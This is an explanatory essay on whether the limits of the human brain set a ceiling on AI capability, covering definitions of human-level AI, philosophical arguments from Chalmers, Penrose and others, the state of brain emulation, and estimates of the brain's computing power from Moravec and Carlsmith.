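# Do the limits of the human brain set a ceiling on AI capability?

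## What it would mean for AI to have a human ceiling

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people do with their minds, such as proving theorems or planning a journey. Human-level intelligence has been a goal of the field since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position: Levels of AGI*). Some people think AI cannot go much beyond that level. Whether they are right depends on whether the limits of the brain have any bearing on the limits of AI, which runs on transistors rather than neurons.

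A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, the basic part of a computer chip. Engineers measure a computer's work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. These counts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Training a model means adjusting those values until its outputs improve, and running it means using the finished values to produce an answer. A language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding successful outputs such as a proof that a checking program accepts.

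### Capability, and which humans

Capability means what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a definition of human-level AI should leave out the inner process, so a machine need not think as people do, or be conscious, to qualify. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also separates capability from how fast a system answers and from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do.

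"Human level" is the harder term to define because people differ so much. It could mean the level of the median person, the best person, or a large group of experts.

Even the median depends on who is sampled. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would score a system by the percentage it outperforms. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's written English with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) The choice of comparison group can greatly affect the result. The median adult cannot translate Japanese, so a poor translation program can outperform the median adult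 while doing worse than the median translator.

Almost every task has a different best person, since nobody is both the world's best chess player and its best surgeon. A machine that equalled the best person at everything would already be more capable overall than any human who has ever lived. The best human performance is also difficult to measure. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile of their sample because the uncertainty in a sample's maximum is difficult to estimate, and they warn that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability.

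*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher standard for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people can do more with better tools, so the human level would otherwise rise over time. In the extreme case, people could reach any level by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer.

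AI systems do not pass these levels on every task at the same time. Current models are already superhuman in many respects and weak in others, and Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to match the median person on most mental tasks will far exceed that person on many of them. A claim that AI has a human ceiling is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tasks and which people it refers to.

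### A ceiling is more than a slowdown

A ceiling is a level that no further effort of a given kind can raise. In a slowdown each gain costs more than the last, but the gains keep coming. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through equations that make the difference plain. Let A stand for capability and dA/dt for the rate at which it grows. Suppose that

dA/dt = k/A

where k is a constant. Every gain makes the next one harder, and A ends up growing roughly as the square root of time. Reaching twice the level takes about four times as long, yet there is no level that A fails to reach eventually. Now suppose instead that

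dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is a large number. While A is small the second term hardly matters, and growth is exponential. As A approaches K the two terms cancel and growth dies away, so K is a ceiling.

A period of flattening progress is compatible with either equation, so a slowdown near the level of the best humans would not by itself show that AI had reached a ceiling there. Ord adds a separate limit, on the pace of progress. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, because chips take time to make and models take time to train, then progress may settle into a straight line or a steady exponential and continue.

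### Three claims inside one word

People who call AI's limits "linked" to the brain's may have any of three claims in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

The human brain sets a floor on what physical systems can do. Brains are physical things, so whatever a brain can do, some physical system can do. This is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because an instance of it exists. It shows that human-level capability is possible but doesn't settle whether anything higher is. In the same way, a runner who covers a mile in four minutes proves that four-minute miles are possible but leaves open whether anyone could run one in three.

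A much stronger claim is that the brain marks a ceiling, the highest level any machine could reach. The existence proof does not support this claim, which would need a separate argument, for instance that brains already do nearly everything that physics or logic permits.

The remaining claim is that AI might stay near the human level because it learns from material people produced. Genewein and colleagues discuss one version of this claim, the "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, which holds that AI systems trained on human concepts cannot discover new ones from raw data. Such a limit could exist even if physics allowed far more capable AI, but it would apply only to systems that learn from human material.

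Arguments about AI's limits often shift from one of these claims to another. Evidence that a language model imitates its training text bears on whether the brain's limits cause limits in AI, but not on what silicon can do. Similarly, the fact that transistors switch faster than neurons fire does not show that the extra speed will help a model trained on human writing produce new ideas.

### Where a ceiling could come from

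Ord's paper, from August 2026, is about AI that helps to build better AI. It lists six places where that process might top out:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, can lose an unbalanced game, and may face systems too chaotic to predict.
- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** The best possible hardware and algorithms still need matter and energy, and the solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.
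- **The hardware paradigm.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The algorithmic paradigm.** The best possible neural network may make poorer use of its computing power than some other design would.
- **Training data.** The available data leave out a lot about many subjects, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words.
- **Earlier stalls.** Progress may give out before any of these, because of some limitation in the AI that begins the process.

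The human brain is not one of these six limits. Any of them could turn out to be at the human level, but for most of them that would be a coincidence, so anyone who expects it should give a reason.

Intelligence cannot peak at the median person, because half of humanity is above that level. It could peak at the most intelligent person only if evolution had produced the best possible reasoner within the size of a skull. A limit on intelligence per unit of resource could fall at the human level only if brains used matter and energy about as well as anything can, and if adding more of both didn't increase intelligence. The limits of silicon chips and neural networks depend on the physics of transistors and the mathematics of learning. They may well be lower than enthusiasts hope, but nothing obvious ties either of them to the level human brains happened to reach.

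Unlike the other limits, training data could hold AI near the human level in particular, because people wrote much of it. The process could also stall early if the AI that begins it has inherited a gap from its human sources. The causal link between human limits and AI limits therefore deserves more attention than the bare claim that nothing can surpass a brain.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will level off around human level, at least if one counts what large groups of AI systems can do together. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power to determine where it stops. Their reason is that digital systems have advantages that grow with more computing power, including faster input and output, larger working memory and exact copying. These advantages make a stop at exactly human level look arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that a single model will keep getting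 cleverer, since a system can read faster and copy itself more easily without having better ideas. Genewein and colleagues' qualification about groups allows for that possibility.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Copying matters here because there is more than one way to exceed a human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. In *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, Grace (2014) compares them to the ways of being a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

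Whether speed, numbers or quality of thinking helps depends on the task. In Grace's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would have the answer ten times sooner, while ten people searching would be only a little faster than one. Extra workers help most when a task splits into parts that they can do at the same time, though they then have to spend effort keeping each other informed. Bostrom therefore allows that some problems may be solvable with better thinking, and perhaps with faster thinking, but not with more workers.

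Suppose the quality of AI stopped exactly at the level of a good human expert. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of work. To do as much in one year, a developer would need 100,000 copies of the AI running at human speed, or 1,000 copies running at 100 times human speed, which *Keep the Future Human* (2023) takes as a bare baseline for superintelligence. By this arithmetic, machines could outperform whole research fields even under a strict human ceiling on quality.

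The arithmetic holds only if the work divides cleanly, and often it does not. Identical copies would also miss the same things. The history of human science gives some reason for caution too. A commenter on Grace's guide reported, from four lists of important advances, that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, which seems likelier if one doubts that a scientific workforce the size of that in 1800 could keep up today's pace. On either explanation, the number of advances grew much more slowly than the number of scientists. A ceiling on quality would therefore still matter for problems that need one very good idea more than many hours of work.

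### How far above depends on the scale

Ord shows that if a machine passes the best human, the size of its lead depends heavily on the scale used to measure it.

His first example is Elo, the chess rating system. Each player has an underlying strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year. After eight years, the same improvement can be described as a gain of 800 points or a hundredfold increase in strength.

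The other example is reliability, which engineers often measure by the mean time between failures. If failures occur at random, a system that fails once in 100 hours on average will complete about 99 per cent of one-hour tasks, and one that fails once in 1,000 hours will complete about 99.9 per cent. The time between failures is ten times longer, but the success rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points. If the system never failed, the time between failures would be infinite, while the success rate would be 100 per cent.

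Ord sees much the same behaviour in a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. It could still be unable to keep learning from experience, and another system could be far more capable at harder tasks of the same kind.

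The choice of scale does not affect whether a machine beats the best human on a given task. Changing from odds to Elo changes the spacing between scores but not their order. It does weaken any argument that relies on the distance between scores, including the argument from coincidence, because the gap between the median person and the best person looks small on some scales and large on others, and researchers have not agreed which scale is the natural one.

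The order itself can change when we measure a different quantity. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn many skills efficiently, so it depends on capability per unit of input. A language model may outscore every lawyer on an exam after training on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. It then ranks above the lawyers on capability, but quite possibly below them on intelligence by Chollet's definition.

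## What the human brain proves about machines

The existence proof takes only a few lines to state.

1. Human brains can think about almost any subject.
2. Human brains are physical systems.
3. If one physical system can do something, people could in principle build another that does it.
4. So people could in principle build a machine at least as capable as a human.

The argument does not mention computers or give a date, but philosophers often defend a stronger version that does both. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would count as AI. Emulating a brain means copying its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An objection can therefore undermine the timeline without showing that emulation is impossible, as several well-known objections do.

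### No single brain does everything

If human-level intelligence means matching the best person at every task, no single brain has it, because nobody is the best at everything. AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, considers a hypothetical case in which each brain has room for the knowledge of only one career. A machine that could do any career would then need far more storage than a brain, and it might cost far more to run.

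AI Impacts fixes the argument by using the whole human population as the example. Together, people can do any task as well as the best person at it, and anyone who wants a task done pays for one person's labour, not for supporting the whole population. This works, but it changes the conclusion, because a population of specialists shows that a large collection of machinery could match the best person at each task, not that a single brain-sized machine could.

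### Whether the brain is a machine

Chalmers calls the brain a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, because every organ of the body appears to be one. A dualist could object that a nonphysical mind intervenes in the brain and changes what people do. Chalmers has some sympathy with milder forms of dualism about consciousness. He finds little evidence for this one, but he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

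A different objection comes from logic. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a human can see that the statement is true, so no machine that follows such rules can equal a human mind. The usual reply is that a person can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about rules as complicated as a whole mind would need.

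The physicist Roger Penrose took up Lucas's argument and added a mechanism. He thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, an ordinary computer, however large, could never do everything a brain does, which would seriously limit AI as engineers now build it. But his proposal depends on physics that no experiment has found. Even if an experiment did find it, the brain would still be an existence proof, because Penrose regards it as a mechanical system. As Chalmers points out, engineers could then try to build devices that use the same quantum processes.

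Chalmers makes a similar reply to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued in 1972 that human thought does not consist of following rules about symbols. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might work by processes below the level of symbols, such as those in a neural network. He was objecting to the AI programs of his day, and most current systems are neural networks.

### Whether people could build one

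Something can be physically possible and still be beyond people's ability to make. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water in Niagara Falls did over the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is possible, since it has already existed, but people may never be able to reproduce it deliberately. They would have to find out where all the water was and then place it so precisely that small errors didn't grow and spoil the match. AI Impacts doubts that building a mind is like this. The difference is presumably that a great many arrangements of matter would produce a mind, whereas only one arrangement of water would reproduce the waterfall.

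In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is. To engineer human-level intelligence, they say, people would have to emulate the brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain does. They hold that no such model is possible for a complex system, and that the brain is one in the technical sense that its behaviour depends on a long history and averages lose essential information about it.

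In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) replies that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved an impossibility. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He did this by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. They show that present mathematical methods fail and cite eminent physicists who doubted that better ones would be found.

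Rapaport's better reply, which holds even if they are right about the mathematics, is that nobody needs a perfect model. People get by with incomplete knowledge of a complicated world, and a self-driving car is an improvement if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Engineers also build things whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. And a machine doesn't have to copy any particular brain, because human intelligence covers a range and the machine only has to fall within it.

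This reply removes most of the force of Landgrebe and Smith's argument as an argument about AI, though it leaves their doubts about brain emulation in place. (Iris van Rooij and colleagues have a separate argument, from the computing time that learning humanlike behaviour from data would take.)

### Consciousness is a separate matter

Some philosophers accept that a machine might behave just as a person does but deny that it would have a mind. In 1980, John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Because this person could give perfect answers without understanding them, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yet Rapaport quotes him saying that our bodies and brains are machines. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, and in particular on the processes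 by which a body keeps itself going.

The existence proof would hold even if Searle and Seth were both right, because its conclusion is about what a machine could do. Seth himself distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. Chalmers sets the issue aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, and Morris and colleagues define capability the same way. A system that produced superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

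Biology could limit AI capability if conscious experience served some function in the brain that no unconscious process could serve. A machine would then fail at some task that people can do, and anyone who holds this view should be able to name it. Chalmers allows that consciousness may help cause behaviour, but he sees little reason to think that a brain emulation couldn't reproduce that role.

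### What evolution's success says about difficulty

Chalmers also bases an argument for human-level AI on evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The argument is about how hard the task is as well as whether it is possible.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) argue in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that we can't tell, at least on its face, from the fact that human intelligence evolved whether producing such intelligence is easy or almost impossible. Even if intelligence like ours evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every species able to wonder about its origins would find that evolution had produced it. The same would be true if intelligence evolved on most such planets. They call this an observation selection effect.

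How much damage it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. They illustrate the question with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes up, learns how the experiment works, and finds that her room is one of the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

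Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails, so finding herself in one of those rooms makes the probability of heads 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence for a world with more people. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she looks at her room number, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

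The self-indication assumption favours worlds where intelligence evolves often, because they contain more observers like us. It favours them so strongly that hardly any biological evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little data. Under the self-sampling assumption, we can't infer how often intelligence evolves from the mere fact that we evolved, so we have to look for evidence unaffected by the selection effect.

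The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants separately evolved impressive abilities. Any intelligent observer will find that intelligence evolved among its own ancestors, however unlikely that was, but nothing guarantees that it will also find intelligence in octopuses. So evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system probably doesn't take extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't show how likely the steps shared by all these animals were, such as the first nervous system, or how likely the final step from clever animal to human was.

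The rest comes from timing. Shulman and Bostrom explain this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. The expected times for the three hardest locks are 1, 10 and 100 hours. But in a successful attempt all five had to open within the hour, and the three slowest took about 15, 17 and 19 minutes. We therefore can't tell from a success how hard each lock was, but we can estimate how many hard locks there were, because the time left over at the end tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next.

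Earth will have been habitable for between five and six billion years in total, of which a little over a billion remain. If evolution had needed seven very unlikely steps, only 21 per cent of the planets where it succeeded would have done so this early, and with more steps the percentage would be lower. If a handful of hard steps were spread over billions of years, it is also very unlikely that two of them happened close together. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

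"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" concludes that the argument from evolution survives, with strong support on one assumption about how to reason from our own existence and perhaps moderate support on the other. That seems fair, but it supports only the claim that intelligence isn't extremely hard to find. Rerunning evolution on computers would be a poor way to find it, because the paper's upper estimate of the computing power needed is more than another century of growth at historical rates would provide. The paper leaves open how much shortcuts would save.

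None of this affects the existence proof. A very lucky event is still a possible one.

### At least human, with no upper limit

The existence proof is an argument that machines could be *at least* as capable as people, and none of its premises sets a limit. Turning it into an argument for a ceiling requires the added premise that evolution found the best design any physical system could have.

Human brains all follow much the same plan, yet people differ greatly in what they can do with them, which makes it awkward to claim that the brain marks the limit of intelligence. If the greatest mathematicians were at that limit, they ought to have the best memories too, and mostly they don't. Trade-offs within the brain may make it impossible to combine the best of every ability, but a trade-off forced by the size of a skull would not apply to a machine the size of a warehouse.

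Evolution was also a poor way to search for intelligence. It selects for reproduction, and Shulman and Bostrom list the ways in which this differs from selecting for brains:

- A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to grow up, and those costs can outweigh the benefit.
- Where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to pay off.
- Much of selection's effect goes into other things, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
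- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on a design that an engineer would abandon.

AI Impacts adds that brains had to run on little energy and heads had to fit through the birth canal. Evolution found something very good despite all these constraints, but it would be surprising if it had found the best possible design.

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same parts. The differences evolved in six million years, a very short time for evolution, and if Shulman and Bostrom are right, they required at most one very unlikely step. Yet humans have built spacecraft that reached the Moon, which is far beyond the sticks chimpanzees use to fish for termites. Some of that gap is due to culture, which lets people build on what others have learned, so it overstates the difference between the brains themselves.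 It still suggests that modest changes to a brain can have very large effects, and it would be an odd coincidence if the most recent ones had brought us to the highest possible level of capability.

Bostrom made a related point in *Superintelligence*. Civilisation develops far faster than brains evolve, so the first species clever enough to build a civilisation will do so before evolution can make it much cleverer. We should therefore expect to be near the minimum intelligence needed to build one. This is the same observer-selection problem, but here it is evidence against a human ceiling.

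Chalmers considers a more careful version of the ceiling claim, in which better minds are possible but human intelligence is a local maximum, so that any small change would make it worse. He finds this unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways that some small change should usually be an improvement, and because designers can skip the small steps and go straight to a quite different design that looks promising.

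People are already at or near the limit on some tasks. AI Impacts gives the examples of noughts and crosses, which an adult can play perfectly, and choosing lunch from a menu, where little is left to gain. These tasks have a best result, so a machine can improve only on speed or cost. People are not at the limit in Go or, it seems, in most of the tasks they find hard, though AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful accounting. The evidence therefore suggests that a ceiling exactly at the human level is unlikely, but it doesn't show how much room there is above that level.

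### From human level upward

Chalmers also has an argument about how machines could get above the human level. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that if an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and the result will be AI+.

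Some methods of producing human-level intelligence can't be improved to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, since parents can't have a more intelligent child by getting better at reproducing. Machine learning looks more promising. If a learning algorithm produced a system as intelligent as an average person, developers might get a more intelligent one by improving the algorithm or training the system for longer. Chalmers thinks the same is true of programs written by hand and of programs that developers evolve by variation and selection.

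The argument depends heavily on the definition of "extendible". A method might be easy to improve at first and then level off, like the growth curve in Ord's paper that approaches a fixed level K. If K lay between the average person and the best person, the method would be extendible in the ordinary sense but would never produce AI+. So the argument also requires each method's ceiling to be above the human range. Whether that is true of machine learning depends on facts such as what the systems learn from, which the definition of "extendible" can't establish.

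Chalmers accepts that brain emulation is not clearly extendible. Making an accurate emulation more accurate doesn't make it cleverer, since a perfect copy of a mediocre chess player plays mediocre chess. Huang, Westover and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence without Restriction Surpassing Human Intelligence with Probability One*, argue that models built at the level of individual cells could approximate the brain's functions with arbitrarily small error, and that AI without restrictions would eventually surpass human intelligence. The first claim doesn't establish the second by itself, because reducing the error only brings the copy closer to the original.

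Human limits would carry over most directly to an AI made by emulating a brain, but emulation might still lead to AI that exceeds those limits. Chalmers suggests that people could modify an emulation to make it more intelligent, or study it to learn how thinking works and use that knowledge in a different design. They could also run it faster.

Suppose someone emulates a good engineer and runs the emulation at 1,000 times the speed of a living brain. The emulation would get through a 40-year career, about 14,600 days, in 14.6 days, including evenings, weekends and sleep. The working hours alone, at 2,000 a year, come to 80,000 and would take it just over three days.

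It is debatable whether running 1,000 times faster takes the emulation beyond human capability. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. If the engineer would never have had an idea in 40 years, the emulation won't have it in a fortnight, and might not have it even after a thousand years of its own time. The emulation would also have to wait for the outside world. A one-day experiment would feel like nearly three years to it, so a fast mathematician would gain far more than a fast biologist. Even so, people with brains of much the same quality took science from Galileo to the transistor in a little over three centuries, which is about four months of thinking at 1,000 times the speed.

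### Where brain emulation stands

All this assumes that somebody can emulate a brain, and so far nobody has emulated a human's or even a mouse's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

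Researchers don't know what level of detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, glia (the brain's supporting cells) and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things that might be necessary besides neurons and synapses. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues argue that a wiring diagram alone certainly isn't enough. Synapses that look alike can behave differently, because their strength depends on which molecules they contain and how these are arranged. Recording the brain's activity doesn't resolve this either, because a model can produce the same activity with many different settings.

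Kording and colleagues propose training a model to predict how a synapse or neuron behaves from a detailed molecular image of it. The training would need many pieces of tissue that have been both imaged and electrically measured, and no such dataset exists. They suggest testing the method first on the retina, because scientists know its inputs and outputs, and say that if it fails even there, the programme fails.

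The fruit fly shows what a model built from a brain's wiring diagram can and cannot do. Scientists have mapped the wiring of the whole adult fly brain, and in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a working model based on it. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected such a model to a simulated body, which then produced several kinds of behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon released the code for the brain model, which came from Shiu's work, but at the time of the report it had not released the new part, the connection to the body.

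Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the model's synapses also don't change with experience, so the fly can't form a memory. That is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to use emulations as workers, because an emulated engineer that couldn't learn would be of little use, however fast it ran. Shiu co-wrote both the *State of Brain Emulation Report* and Kording and colleagues' paper, so the criticism that wiring isn't enough comes partly from the scientist whose model Eon used.

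Computing power is not the main obstacle. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that in 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the supercomputer Fugaku. The team built the model from general databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

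Researchers lack detailed measurements of brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has yet recorded every pulse from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The best methods can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex without detecting individual pulses, or tens of thousands of neurons if they must detect each pulse.

The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, projects that the cost per neuron will approach $1 by 2030. At $1 each, the total would be $86 billion for the wiring alone.

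The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues and describes a further difficulty in copying a human brain. The microscopes that can trace synapses generally need preserved tissue, so they can't follow a living person's brain as it changes. In 2024 a landmark project mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. Zhang and colleagues expect models of individual people to combine a few detailed maps like this one with whole-brain scans and averages from many brains.

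A Stanford initiative announced in November 2026 will train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. A model trained to match brain data could also successfully simulate the brain without emulating it.

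The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts one a few decades away. Emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars, according to the summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report. Eon is more ambitious and plans to emulate a mouse, which has 70 million neurons, within two years of its fly emulation. The Blue Brain Project is a reason for caution about such plans. It set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and several of its goals proved harder to reach than expected, according to an article for the same report.

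Estimates of the time and money needed to map a brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust thought that a wiring map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to check the tracing. Maximilian Schons, who led the report, now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, thanks to better microscopy and AI that does the checking. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he writes that the first human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades. He took up the subject hoping that brain emulations would help make advanced AI safe, but he is less sure of that now because AI is developing so fast.

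## The brain as a yardstick in AI forecasts

Most forecasters who use the brain estimate how much computing it does, work out when developers will be able to afford that much, and treat the date as a guide to when AI might match people. They don't plan to emulate the brain, and they can use it as a yardstick for progress without understanding how it works, as long as they can put a number on its computing.

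### Scaling up from the eye

Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, got his number from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec was a roboticist, and robot vision programs already did some of the retina's work. His calculation has four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
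2. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes ten million of these detections a second.
3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion (10⁹) instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

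Moravec based his date on the price of computing. In 1998 the most powerful supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of 10¹⁴, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The amount of computing that $1,000 could buy had been growing exponentially for decades, and he extended that trend to arrive at the 2020s.

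To connect hardware to ability, Moravec needed the further claim that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get better computers. Robin Hanson questioned this claim in a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He asked whether, if the pace depends on the median researcher's computer, we should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire everyone else.

### Carlsmith's four methods

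Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is a much more thorough attempt. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task the brain can, given the right software.

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the brain's signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, then between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ pulses arrive at synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each pulse gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks the same range would probably also cover the process that determines whether each neuron fires, and perhaps the changes involved in learning. He expects the brain's other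 signals to add little, because most are slower or less precisely targeted.

The true figure could lie well outside this range. One research team needed a large neural network to predict the behaviour of a single detailed model neuron, and treating the whole brain the same way would take 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and partly duplicate one another's work, so a program might not need to model each of them. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger.

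The functional method takes the computing that software uses to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did. Carlsmith notes that the brain is a thousand to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by that range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement, and neural networks that predict its output use at least 10,000 times as much computing as Moravec assumed. Scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith also compares image-recognition networks with the visual cortex, which gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, though he calls two of the inputs "very made-up".

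His limit method is based on the brain's power use, about 20 watts, and the minimum heat that physics requires a computer to give off for each bit it erases (the Landauer limit). An ideal computer running on 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁹ if it did arithmetic the way current chips do. This isn't a strict upper bound, because the brain's operations may not erase bits as a chip's do. Several experts were still confident that matching the brain would not take more FLOP/s than this.

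The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. A comparison with the V100, a graphics processor, suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, while one with supercomputers suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either comparison and gave both little weight.

He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave a probability of less than 10 per cent that it takes more than 10²¹. A V100 could already do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, so Moravec's hardware forecast was close. But if each synapse stores about a byte, it would take at least 3,000 V100s to store as much on their chips as a brain does.

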